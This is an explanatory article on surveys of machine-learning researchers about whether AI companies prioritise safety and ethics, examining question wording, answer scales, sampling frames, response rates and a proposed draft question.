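# Surveys of machine-learning researchers on whether AI companies put safety and ethics first

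## What the surveys ask and who has run them

Machine-learning researchers are people who have published or presented work on machine learning, the methods behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2016, several teams have surveyed them about AI and the companies that build it, asking how much they trust those companies, whether safety gets enough priority, and whether industry has too much say over the field. Readers will most likely see the results reduced to one claim, that AI researchers do not trust AI companies to put safety first.

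Press versions of that claim differ widely in what they are based on. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), headlined "Don't trust tech CEOs on AI", reported how 216 computer science professors judged executives, not what they thought the companies put first. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, wrote that few really trust the industry, a statement about people in general. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported warnings from two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, about safeguards that AI labs had not put in place internally. Those warnings may well be right, but they are the views of two people and not survey results.

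To support the claim, a survey would have to ask AI researchers explicitly about AI companies, and about what those companies do now rather than what they ought to do or may do in ten years. Because "first" is a ranking, the question would have to compare safety with something that competes with it, such as profit or an early release date. Ethics would need a separate question, because a company might spend heavily on stopping its models from helping to make weapons and still train them on writers' work without permission. A respondent could not report both in a single answer about "safety and ethics". The organisers would also have to choose respondents in a way that allows some inference about researchers who did not take part.

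### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The main surveys include questions that are close to this one but not the same. In their 2019 survey of researchers, Zhang and colleagues gave authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, a list of organisations that included Facebook, and asked how much they trusted each to shape AI in the public interest. The answers can show which companies respondents trust more, but not why they distrust a company. A respondent may think that a firm puts profit first, or that it means well but is not competent to control what it builds. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of the general public, has a separate item for each of these suspicions.

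Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked AI experts how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The question covers companies as a group, so someone who thinks well of one laboratory and badly of another has to average the two opinions before answering. The word "use" also makes the group much larger, since it includes companies such as a bank that buys a chatbot.

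AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. The question does not mention companies. A respondent may want more safety research because she thinks governments and universities fund too little of it, and have no complaint about any company. Someone who thinks companies neglect safety may still answer "about the same" if she believes the existing research does little good.

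In a University College London (UCL) survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked whether the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) put a similar question about private firms to specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. "Priorities" in the UCL question refers to what the field works on, so a professor could answer yes simply because her university cannot afford the computers, and still think the big laboratories handle safety rather well.

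A researcher might trust one AI company but have little confidence in the rest. She might also want more safety research because her government funds hardly any, and not mind that industry leads the field. These answers are consistent, but a journalist could present her as a critic or a supporter of the companies by choosing which answer to print.

| Survey | Organiser | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Which of the four questions |
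|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 researcher survey | Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | Trust in named firms; priority for safety |
| ESPAI, 2023 round | AI Impacts | 11–24 October 2023 | Authors who published in 2022 at six leading venues | 2,778 | Priority for safety |
| Pew expert survey | McClain and colleagues, Pew Research Center | 14 August–31 October 2024 | US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | Confidence in companies as a group |
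| UCL survey | O'Donovan and colleagues, UCL | 20 June–22 July 2024 | Authors of AI papers posted on arXiv, 2020–2024 | 4,260 | Industry's influence on research |

AI Impacts also ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2024, so it is the only one of these surveys that can show change over time. The organisers gave each participant a random selection of the questions, so only 1,329 people, fewer than half of all respondents, answered the one on safety research.

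All of this fieldwork took place in 2024 or earlier, and the survey with a trust question about individual firms dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Using these surveys to show what researchers think of AI companies in late 2026 assumes that opinion has not changed, even though the companies have changed a great deal.

### The direct question

The surveys that come closest to asking directly whether AI companies put safety first are of the general public, so they are not evidence of what researchers think. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* includes an item on whether people trust the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to "put safety over profits". The study converts the answers "no", "not sure" and "yes" to 1, 4 and 7 and averages them with the answers to two other items, so its analysis does not treat this item separately. In September 2026,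 Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 US adults about companies' own efforts to prevent serious harm from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

The survey of academics that comes closest to this question is the one behind the Axios headline. In October 2023 The Generation Lab (2023), a polling company, asked the 216 professors how they felt about the "ethics and intent" of the individuals leading the most influential AI companies. The options ranged from extremely honest and trustworthy to extremely dishonest and untrustworthy. The professors were therefore judging character rather than priorities, and a chief executive may be entirely honest about putting growth first. The respondents were also professors of computer science in general, from 67 of the top 100 US programmes, so a database specialist's answer counted as much as a machine-learning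 specialist's.

Other surveys ask about the future or about what companies should do. In Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), 602 developers, business leaders, researchers and activists predicted whether most AI systems in use by 2030 would follow ethical principles focused on the public good. The question covered "organizations of all sorts", and Pew describes the survey as nonscientific. GovAI's *New Survey* asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what laboratories building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) should do. Their answers do not show whether laboratories already do these things.

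Recent surveys have not filled the gap. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes questions about the arrival of AGI, the largest risks and the proper pace of development. The UCL team's longer account of its survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), highlights thirteen findings, including one on who sets research agendas but none on whether companies put safety first. Some survey may have asked researchers this directly, but the question is rare enough that any claim about their answers should quote its wording.

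The organisers' aims explain part of this. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked for predictions. ESPAI, for example, asked for forecasts on 39 tasks. The Pew and UCL teams wanted to compare researchers with the public, which favours questions that both groups can answer.

Researchers are worth surveying because they understand the technology, and because many of them can choose where to work, so a company that loses their trust may lose their labour. Cyrus Beschloss, chief executive of The Generation Lab, told Axios that such people can "look under the hood" of what the companies release. But few researchers attend the meetings where companies make the decisions that would show whether safety comes first, such as whether to delay a launch or how much computing power to give a safety team. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked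 in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues add that, as more of the work moves into companies, commercial secrecy could make it harder to reach the researchers there, who have the best view of these decisions.

### Terms from survey research

A *sampling frame* is the list from which a survey's organisers choose whom to invite. Pollsters sampling US adults can start from residential addresses. No comparable list of AI researchers exists, so O'Donovan and colleagues compiled one of 165,226 authors from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Such a list leaves out engineers at AI companies who never publish, even if they know the field well.

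The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answered. GovAI wrote to 92 experts and received 51 responses, a rate of 55.4%. The rate depends on whether unfinished questionnaires count as responses.

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. Suppose that organisers invite 10,000 researchers, half of whom distrust AI companies. If the distrustful half feel strongly and 20% of them reply, while only 10% of the others do, the organisers will receive 1,000 distrustful answers and 500 trusting ones. They will report that 67% of respondents distrust the companies, although the true figure among those invited is 50%. A low response rate makes a larger error possible but does not prove that one has occurred.

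The *margin of error* measures how far a result from a random sample is likely to stray from the true figure by chance alone. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 3 percentage points for a result of 50% from 1,000 people. It does not account for non-response bias. In the invented example, the margin would be a little over 2 points, but the result would be 17 points off. A margin of error printed beside a survey of researchers can therefore make the result seem more reliable than it is. Axios distinguished its survey of professors from a random-sample poll with an estimated margin. McClain and colleagues had no reliable figures on the whole population of AI experts to use in correcting their sample, and they present their results as the views of only those who responded.

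A *Likert scale* is a set of ordered answer options. GovAI used one with five steps, from "strongly agree" through "neither agree nor disagree" to "strongly disagree", and offered "I don't know" as a separate choice. Reports often combine neighbouring steps. If 10% of respondents strongly agree with a statement and 45% somewhat agree, a journalist can accurately write in a headline that 55% agree, but readers won't learn that most of them agree only somewhat.

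A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than by a change in opinion. AI Impacts tests for this by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. In 2023 it asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

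## Wording a question about trust in technology companies

The organisers of the four main surveys made different choices about whom to name, what to ask and how people could answer. The ESPAI wording below comes from the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the questions have stayed almost identical between rounds.

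| Survey | What respondents had to judge | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | How far they trusted an organisation to act in the public interest, supposing that it could strongly shape advanced AI | 0 to 3, for each of five organisations drawn at random |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI | How much priority society should give AI safety research, compared with the priority it has now | Five steps from "much less" to "much more", with "about the same" in the middle |
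| McClain and colleagues, Pew | Their confidence "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | A great deal, quite a bit, some, not too much, none; not sure |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, UCL | "The technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research" | Agree–disagree scale |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, UCL | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Free text |

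### Whom to name

A survey designer can ask about a single firm, about companies in general or about the whole technology industry. Naming a firm gives the most practical answer, because a regulator deciding which laboratory to inspect, or a student deciding where to apply, learns little from an opinion of the whole sector. But a general question is shorter, stays current longer and does not require respondents to rate firms they barely know.

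Questions about technology companies in general can get quite different answers from questions about named companies. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018 for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI in the public's interest. The survey also asked about Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and people trusted each of them less than "tech companies". An answer about companies in general is therefore not an average of answers about particular ones. Perhaps people think of smaller or better-liked firms when they read "tech companies", or perhaps seeing a company's name reminds them of a scandal it was involved in.

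Facebook came last by some distance, two months after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak. The scandal may not fully explain the result, because Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a pilot survey in July 2017, before the scandal began.

A further difficulty is that some researchers work for the company they are rating or receive grants from it. Survey organisers can ask respondents where they work and report employees' ratings of their own employer separately.

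Listing companies together can also lead respondents to rate them against each other. Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent a grid of five names drawn at random from 15. Someone who gives Facebook a 1 may give Microsoft a 2 to distinguish them, even if she would have given Microsoft a 1 on its own. Random draws prevent any firm from always appearing with the same others. They also let analysts check for this effect by comparing Microsoft's ratings from people who had Facebook in their five with its ratings from people who did not.

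Having each person rate only some of the companies reduces the sample for each one. When people rate five companies out of 15, only a third of them rate any one company, or about 667 of the 2,000 adults. The same design would leave at most 175 of the 524 respondents in the 2019 researcher survey for each company, with a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points.

The UCL survey uses the phrase "the technology industry", which includes chipmakers and phone companies as well as AI laboratories. The phrase suits a question about who steers a field of research, since a chipmaker can do that too, but it is too broad for a question about safety before release. There, "companies that train the most capable AI models" would be closer to what the designer wants to know.

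### What the company has to do

McClain and colleagues asked whether companies would "develop and use" AI responsibly. Survey researchers call this a double-barrelled question, because it combines two questions that a person might answer differently. Someone who trusts OpenAI to build a model carefully but expects insurers to use it badly cannot answer accurately. The published percentages will not reveal the problem, because such people may choose a middle option or answer for whichever half they care about more. To detect it, the organisers would have to ask half the sample about developing AI and the other half about using it.

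Zhang and Dafoe asked the public how confident they were in organisations to "develop AI" and, separately, to "manage the development and use of AI", both in the public's best interests. The results for tech companies were 44% and 41%. With about 667 people rating them on each question, chance alone could explain the gap. The public apparently did not distinguish much between the two wordings. This is only weak evidence that the wording would not matter to researchers, who know that training a model and selling a product built on it are different jobs, often done by different companies.

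The word "responsibly" causes a separate problem because each respondent has to decide what it covers. One may think of copyright and another of models that help people make weapons. McClain and colleagues also interviewed 30 of their experts, and one who worked for a private company meant two different things by responsibility within a few sentences. This expert first said that companies "have a ton of responsibility", meaning a duty, and then doubted that responsibility, meaning care, counts for as much when companies decide what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

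Vague wording lets people weigh whatever matters to them, and it suits a question that the general public also has to answer. But it produces only an overall judgment, which can't be treated as a finding about safety testing. Zhang and Dafoe's standard, "in the best interests of the public", has the same limitation. They suggest that future surveys also measure other parts of trust, such as competence, transparency and honesty.

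The designer must also choose whether to ask about a real situation or a hypothetical one. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers in 2019 to suppose that each organisation was in a position to strongly shape advanced AI. Respondents could then rate organisations of very different sizes as if all had that influence. Without this assumption, a low rating for a small non-profit might mean only that the respondent thinks it has no influence.

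However, the supposition changes what people are judging. A researcher may be content with how Google behaves today, while it has competitors and regulators, and still not want it to have that much power. Her low rating would then be an objection to concentrated power, and would be weak evidence about Google's present conduct.

People answer ESPAI's question on safety research relative to its current level of priority, and they may disagree about what that level is. Suppose two researchers both think that a tenth of AI research should be on safety. If one believes the present share is 2% and the other believes it is 15%, one will answer "much more" and the other "less", although they want the same share. This also complicates comparisons over time. If the proportion answering "more" stays the same while safety research grows tenfold, the amount of safety research that researchers want has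 grown too.

Before this question, AI Impacts defined AI safety research as work whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI rather than to improve its capabilities. The examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, and policy research on how to "maximize the public benefits of AI". Few people would want less of that, and the question includes no trade-off. Telling respondents that the money would come out of other AI research would make the question a harder test of priorities.

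### Answer scales and "don't know"

On Pew's five-point scale, 3% of the experts had a great deal of confidence in companies, 13% quite a bit, 27% some, 39% not too much and 16% none. Another 1% were not sure, and 1% did not answer. In their main text, McClain and colleagues combine the two lowest options and report that 55% had little or no confidence. The figure is accurate, but most of the remaining 45% chose "some confidence", and readers may assume that they all trust the companies.

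"Some" is hard to classify. It is the middle of the five options, but a person who says she has some confidence in her doctor probably means mild praise, or possibly mild criticism. The table shows how much the results depend on how "some" is classified.

| How the answers are grouped | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 16% | 8% |
| At least some | 43% | 32% |
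| Not too much or none | 55% | 59% |
| Not too much or none, leaving out "not sure" and no answer | 56% | 65% |

A writer could use the third row, where experts and the public are 4 points apart, to show that the two groups agree, or use the first row to say that experts are twice as likely to have real confidence in companies. The safest course is to print all five options, and for the organisers to announce before fieldwork how they will combine them.

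Comparing answers given on different scales can also suggest a false trend. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 44% of US adults had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to develop AI. In 2024, 8% of respondents to the Pew survey of the public chose one of the top two options. Trust may well have fallen in those six years, but these figures cannot show by how much. "A fair amount" is probably a lower standard than "quite a bit", and 32% of Pew respondents chose one of the top three options. The two surveys also asked about different companies and different tasks.

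An even number of options, such as the 0 to 3 scale in the 2019 researcher survey, removes the midpoint and makes people lean one way. That helps when the designer needs to separate supporters from critics, but it forces a choice on people whose opinion is in between. Organisers who use numbers are also tempted to publish averages, which can hide disagreement. If half of respondents give a company 0 and half give it 3, its average is 1.5, the same as if they had split evenly between 1 and 2. Readers need the full distribution to see whether the company is controversial.

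A "don't know" option separates people who have no opinion from people with a middling one. The usual argument against it is that some respondents will use it to avoid thinking. AI Impacts did not offer it when asking about safety research in 2022. Respondents rarely skip ESPAI questions. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Respondents in 2022 who had no idea how much safety research exists therefore presumably chose an answer anyway, quite possibly "about the same".

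A "don't know" option matters most in comparisons, because the public uses it far more often than researchers do. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their text or images. Among academic researchers, 47% said yes, compared with 37% in a survey of the UK public. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among members of the public who gave an opinion, 49% (37/75) said yes, which nearly closes the gap.

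An "I don't know" option is hard to leave out when a question covers lesser-known organisations. About one in five of the adults Zhang and Dafoe surveyed chose it for some of the less familiar bodies on the list, even though they could read a short description by moving the mouse over the name.

### Agreeing with a statement

O'Donovan and colleagues asked how much people agreed that industry plays "too big a role" in setting priorities. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, especially if they have no firm view, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) note in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than five decades of research have documented it.

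A habit of agreeing with survey statements could create a majority. In an invented sample of 100 researchers, 40 firmly believe that industry's role is too big, 40 firmly believe that it is not, and 20 have no settled view. If 15 of those 20 agree with any statement put to them, 55 people will agree that the role is too big. If the organisers had instead stated that the role is *not* too big, 55 would have agreed with that. Organisers can detect this bias by randomly giving half the sample one statement and half the other. If the two shares who agree add up to clearly more than 100%, some people are agreeing out of habit.

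The phrase "too big" also loses information, because a respondent who disagrees may think that industry's role is about right or that it should be bigger, and the organisers cannot tell which. An item-specific question, whose options describe industry's role itself, would avoid this. The options could be much too small, somewhat too small, about right, somewhat too big and much too big.

Experiments comparing the two formats have had mixed results, though more favour item-specific questions than agree–disagree ones. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) found little evidence that switching to item-specific questions improves the data, although the American National Election Study had recently made that change. Agreement bias also tends to be weaker among people with more schooling, and 71% of the UCL respondents had a PhD. The bias probably does not account for most of the agreement that the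 UCL team found, but nobody can measure its share without a reversed statement.

Pew Research Center (2010) explained that it sometimes keeps agree–disagree questions it has doubts about because the trend data are too valuable to lose. A new survey has no trend to protect, so its designer can choose the better format.

### Open questions and lists

Closed questions limit people to the answers that the designer thought of. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI on similar grounds, arguing that its questions about the probability of catastrophe leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They asked an open question about the one thing that most worried people about AI and received 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team reduced these to 51, then sorted the rest by hand, giving each answer up to three categories.

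Only 2.1% of the answers fell under "tech companies" and 3.2% under "profit-driven", but a majority of the same respondents agreed that industry has too big a role. The low percentages therefore don't show that few researchers worry about companies. An open question that asks for only one concern measures what worries people most, so someone who answers "disinformation" may also distrust the companies but have no chance to say so.

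How the answers are sorted also affects the count. The team's example of an answer about "malicious use" includes a complaint about "profit-hungry corporations", while irresponsibility and the concentration of power have separate categories. A reader cannot simply add these percentages, because one answer may appear in several categories. Anyone who wants to know how many researchers mentioned companies at all would have to recount from the answers themselves.

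Pew Research Center describes combining open and closed questions by asking an open question in a small pilot, then turning the most common answers into the options of a closed one. A pilot could ask researchers why they do or do not trust AI companies, and the main survey could then list the most common reasons as options.

If a survey asks people for their reasons, they should answer yes or no to each one in turn. The UCL team instead let people tick every possible harm from AI that applied, but in that format an unticked box may mean either "no" or that the respondent did not read that far. In an experiment with 4,581 US adults, Pew Research Center (2019) randomly gave half of them a tick-all list of misfortunes, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and asked the other half about each one separately. The two formats sometimes produce very different estimates.

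### What comes before the question

McClain and colleagues asked about confidence in the US government to regulate AI next to the question on companies, and randomised which came first. Someone who has just reported no confidence in the government might judge companies more kindly by contrast, or might carry her low opinion over to them. Random order doesn't prevent these effects, but it keeps them from pushing everybody's answers in the same direction and lets analysts compare the two groups to see whether the order mattered.

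The team also reversed the order of the answer options for some respondents. The order may matter less than survey designers fear. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey of US adults, reversed the options in questions about birth control for teenagers and, among Catholics, papal infallibility. It found no meaningful differences and no sign that putting "agree" first increased agreement. The Catholics could see all the options on a card, much as people taking an online survey can on a screen, so surveys of researchers may also be fairly safe from this effect.

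The effect of earlier questions in a survey is harder to deal with. In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, the question on safety research came in the sixth of seven blocks. By then respondents had estimated the probability that highly advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, with human extinction as the example. Thinking about extinction could well make people want more safety research. Because everyone went through the blocks in the same order, the results can't show whether it did.

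Examples of beneficial uses may make respondents more trusting of AI companies. Before asking US adults whether they supported developing AI, Zhang and Dafoe showed them five uses of it from a list that included diagnosing diseases and blocking spam but no weapons. A survey designer who explains AI before asking about companies has to choose examples that don't bias respondents for or against them.

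The largest framing effect in the field appeared in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts describes. Some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. AI Impacts knows of no similar case and doubts that it would often recur. Answers on a four- or five-point trust scale cannot shift nearly as much, but they can also depend on what people have just read.

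### Comparing researchers with the public

Zhang and colleagues compared their researchers with the US adults whom Zhang and Dafoe had surveyed a year earlier, but the two groups had answered different questions. The public rated its *confidence* in organisations to *develop* AI, or to *manage* its development and use. Researchers rated their *trust* in organisations to *shape* advanced AI, assuming the organisations had the power to do so. The public sample was also American, while the NeurIPS and ICML authors came from many countries.

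Researchers who rated a company lower than the public did might think less of it, but they might equally have been reacting to the word "advanced" or to the thought of one organisation having so much influence. OpenAI also changed between the two surveys. The public survey described it as a non-profit, but in March 2019, before the researchers answered, it announced that it was becoming a "capped-profit" company.

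Comparing how each group ranks the organisations is safer than comparing their ratings. If the researchers' wording lowers every rating by about the same amount, the ranking will stay mostly the same. The wording will still affect the ranking somewhat, because supposing that an organisation is powerful makes more difference for a small charity than for Google.

McClain and colleagues avoided the mismatch by asking experts and the public the same question. But the same words can still mean different things to the two groups. O'Donovan and colleagues warn of this in their own comparisons, because researchers are likely to understand the terms more technically. An expert asked about "U.S. companies" may think of the few laboratories that train large models, while a member of the public may think of her bank's chatbot. O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers from 92 countries with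 the UK public, though they found no major differences between the UK-based researchers and the rest.

The best design would give a random half of the researchers the exact wording used with the public and the other half a more precise version. The first half's answers could be compared fairly with the public's. The difference between the halves would show how much the wording changed the answers.

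### A draft question on safety and speed of release

The draft below is about what companies do now, and it compares safety with a specific competing priority. The same note would come before both versions: "Safety work means testing a model for ways it could cause serious harm, and fixing the problems found."

> **Version A.** Think of the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the past 12 months, when more safety work would have delayed a release, which did these companies usually put first: the safety work or the release date?
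>
> Safety work, almost always / Safety work, more often than not / Each about equally often / Release date, more often than not / Release date, almost always / The two rarely conflicted / I don't know enough to say

> **Version B.** Think of the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the past 12 months, when keeping to a release date would have meant less safety work, which did these companies usually put first: the release date or the safety work?
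>
> Release date, almost always / Release date, more often than not / Each about equally often / Safety work, more often than not / Safety work, almost always / The two rarely conflicted / I don't know enough to say

The question has no statement to agree with, and its options are symmetrical. Version A presents delay as the drawback of safety, and version B presents lost safety work as the drawback of speed. Each respondent would see one version, chosen at random. With 1,000 respondents, 500 for each version, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The organisers should then publish both results, not just the average. Such a difference would show that the answers depend on wording, but not whether the order or the description of the drawback had caused it.

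The answer options include "The two rarely conflicted" because the question otherwise assumes a conflict that some researchers may not see. Many respondents will probably choose "I don't know enough to say", since few researchers watch these decisions being made, and a large share choosing it would itself be a finding. A follow-up should ask whether people based their answer on their own work at such a company, conversations with people there, company documents or the news.

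The draft question still covers companies as a group, so the organisers might follow it with the same question about two named firms, each on its own screen. It also leaves out ethics, which needs its own question, such as whether companies put creators' permission ahead of getting more training data.

The organisers should test the question in interviews before using it. AI Impacts had test respondents take its survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they reached their answers. Pew Research Center also often tests new questions with qualitative research. Twenty interviews in two rounds of ten would be a reasonable start, with people from universities and from AI companies, including some who work on safety and some who do not. Half of each round would see version A and half version B.

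After each person has answered, the interviewer would ask:

- Which companies did you have in mind?
- What did you count as safety work?
- Can you describe a release from the past year that influenced your answer?
- Why did you choose that option and not the one next to it?
- Did any part of the question seem to push you towards an answer?

The organisers should decide in advance what would count as failure. If three of the first ten people think of companies that only buy AI models, the opening sentence needs rewriting. If people choose "each about equally often" and then explain that they have no idea, the organisers could try moving or rewording the "don't know" option. The second round would test the corrected wording on ten new people.

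The organisers could then pilot the question with a few hundred researchers, with an optional box for comments on how they interpreted it, as in the AI Impacts questionnaire. They could also use the pilot to check whether people read the question as intended. Pew Research Center once considered whether some people who call religion "very important" in their lives might mean that it is important in a bad way. In its 2007 survey, 56% of all respondents had chosen that answer but only 3% of atheists had, which suggested that few people read it that way. The organisers could look at researchers who complain in the comment box that companies rush their releases. If many of them had also answered that safety work almost always comes first, the question would need another round of interviews.

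## Choosing whom to ask and dealing with those who do not answer

The four teams had no register of AI researchers to draw on, so each built its own list, and the lists contain rather different people. On every list, most people did not reply to the invitation. How well a survey represents AI researchers' views of companies therefore depends on who was on its list and whether the people who replied think like those who did not.

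### Four lists and the people missing from them

The 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) went to people whose papers NeurIPS or ICML had accepted in 2018, and to some authors from the 2015 conferences who had taken part in the first ESPAI. Both conferences are selective and mostly publish new methods. The team acknowledges that the list may underrepresent industry researchers who concentrate on products.

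*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round of ESPAI, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept NeurIPS and ICML and added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 58% of participants had published at one of the two original conferences, and their forecasts were very similar to those of the full sample. Going from two leading venues to six therefore seems to change little, at least for forecasts, but the comparison can't show how people who don't publish would have answered.

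O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv because researchers in companies and the public sector use it too. They collected 43,325 papers from four subject classes: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. Authors could be on the resulting list without having a paper accepted by a conference, and the list includes chemists who use AI tools and social scientists who study them. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involves AI, but 32 said it does not involve AI at all. University and research staff still made up 77% of the respondents, though the share of company staff may be higher on the list than among the respondents.

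McClain and colleagues at Pew compiled a list of authors and speakers from 21 conferences, a mix of academic conferences such as NeurIPS and AAAI, trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and conferences on ethics and fairness. Of the four lists, only Pew's could include company staff who have never published. But companies probably choose speakers partly because they represent the company well, and a manager who gives a talk on AI in banking may never have done any machine-learning research. Of Pew's respondents, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Four in ten were students.

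| Survey | People on the list | People missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 researcher survey | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | Company staff who do not publish; most specialists in AI ethics and policy |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | Company staff who do not publish; people who publish only at ethics conferences |
| UCL survey | Authors of arXiv papers in four subject classes, January 2020 to February 2024 | Company staff who do not publish; researchers who post their papers elsewhere |
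| Pew expert survey | US-based authors and speakers at 21 conferences | Company staff who neither publish nor speak in public; everyone outside the US |

These gaps matter more for a question about companies than for a forecast, because the engineers who test models before release may know best how their employers handle a safety problem found late.

Organisers can correct part of this problem before sending any invitations. Papers usually state where their authors work, so organisers can divide a list by employer and invite a larger share of the company authors. For example, if 2,000 of the 10,000 people on a list work in companies, organisers could invite all 2,000 and another 2,000 from the remaining 8,000. At a response rate of 15%, each group would give about 300 answers, enough to report the groups separately with a margin of error of about 6 points for each. For an overall figure,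 the organisers would count each answer from people who don't work in companies four times, because they invited only a quarter of that group.

Staff who never publish would still be missing. Organisers could look for them on professional networking sites, which Pew's researchers used to check whether people lived in the US. Organisers should report the answers from people found this way separately, since nobody knows how complete such a search is.

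### What the response rates count

The published response rates range from 7.6% to 17%, but the teams counted different things. The table shows rates recomputed from the published numbers.

| Survey | Responses counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 researcher survey | 524 who completed at least part | 3,030 people contacted | 17.3% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 who answered at least one question | 18,459 working addresses | 15.0% |
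| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,650 who finished | 20,066 addresses | 13.2% |
| UCL survey | 7,595 who started | 99,516 people invited | 7.6% |
| UCL survey | 5,318 who completed | 99,516 people invited | 5.3% |
| UCL survey | 4,260 whose answers the team analysed | 99,516 people invited | 4.3% |
| Pew expert survey | 1,013 who completed | 7,933 addresses | 12.8% |
| Pew expert survey | 1,013 who completed | 8,348 people on the list, less those found ineligible | 12.1% |

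Of the researchers the UCL team invited, 7.6% started the questionnaire. The published results come from a smaller group, 4.3% of those invited, so 4.3% is the relevant figure for judging how many of the invited researchers a percentage describes.

Pew, by contrast, published the lower of its two possible response rates. Its researchers identified 8,377 people but found no email address for 444. They counted these 444 as people who might have been eligible, and removed only the 29 who turned out not to live in the US or not to work on AI. Dividing the 1,013 respondents by the remaining 8,348 people gives the published rate of 12%.

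Sources also disagree about how many people were sent the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues give 3,030, while Grace and colleagues give 2,652, which would make the response rate 19.8%. Perhaps the lower number leaves out the authors carried over from 2016. Zhang and colleagues' figure is safer to quote because they ran the survey.

The fairest way to compare response rates is to divide the number of completed questionnaires by the number of all addresses the organisers wrote to. On this measure, the response rate was 13.2% for ESPAI, 12.8% for Pew and 5.3% for UCL. We can't calculate it for the 2019 survey because the team reported only how many people completed some part of the questionnaire.

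Payment probably explains some of the difference. UCL paid respondents nothing. The 2019 team gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card, an average of $25 each. ESPAI's organisers first offered $50 to one of two small groups, then extended the offer to everyone because the paid group answered at a substantially higher rate. Pew ran a similar trial with 400 people and settled on $25.

Timing may also affect response rates. Pew's first 600 invitations went out in mid-August and produced very few answers, so the researchers waited for the academic year to begin. The UCL survey ran from late June to late July, when many academics are away or at conferences.

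As a benchmark for response rates, AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26%, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. ESPAI did quite well by that standard, though people now receive far more email than they did in 2003.

### Who answered

A survey team can check whether its respondents resemble its non-respondents by looking up both groups online. Zhang and colleagues did this with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%) and to be doctoral students (a third against a fifth). They also had a lower average h-index (14 against 20), which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. The team reported no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias".

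Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person on the list.

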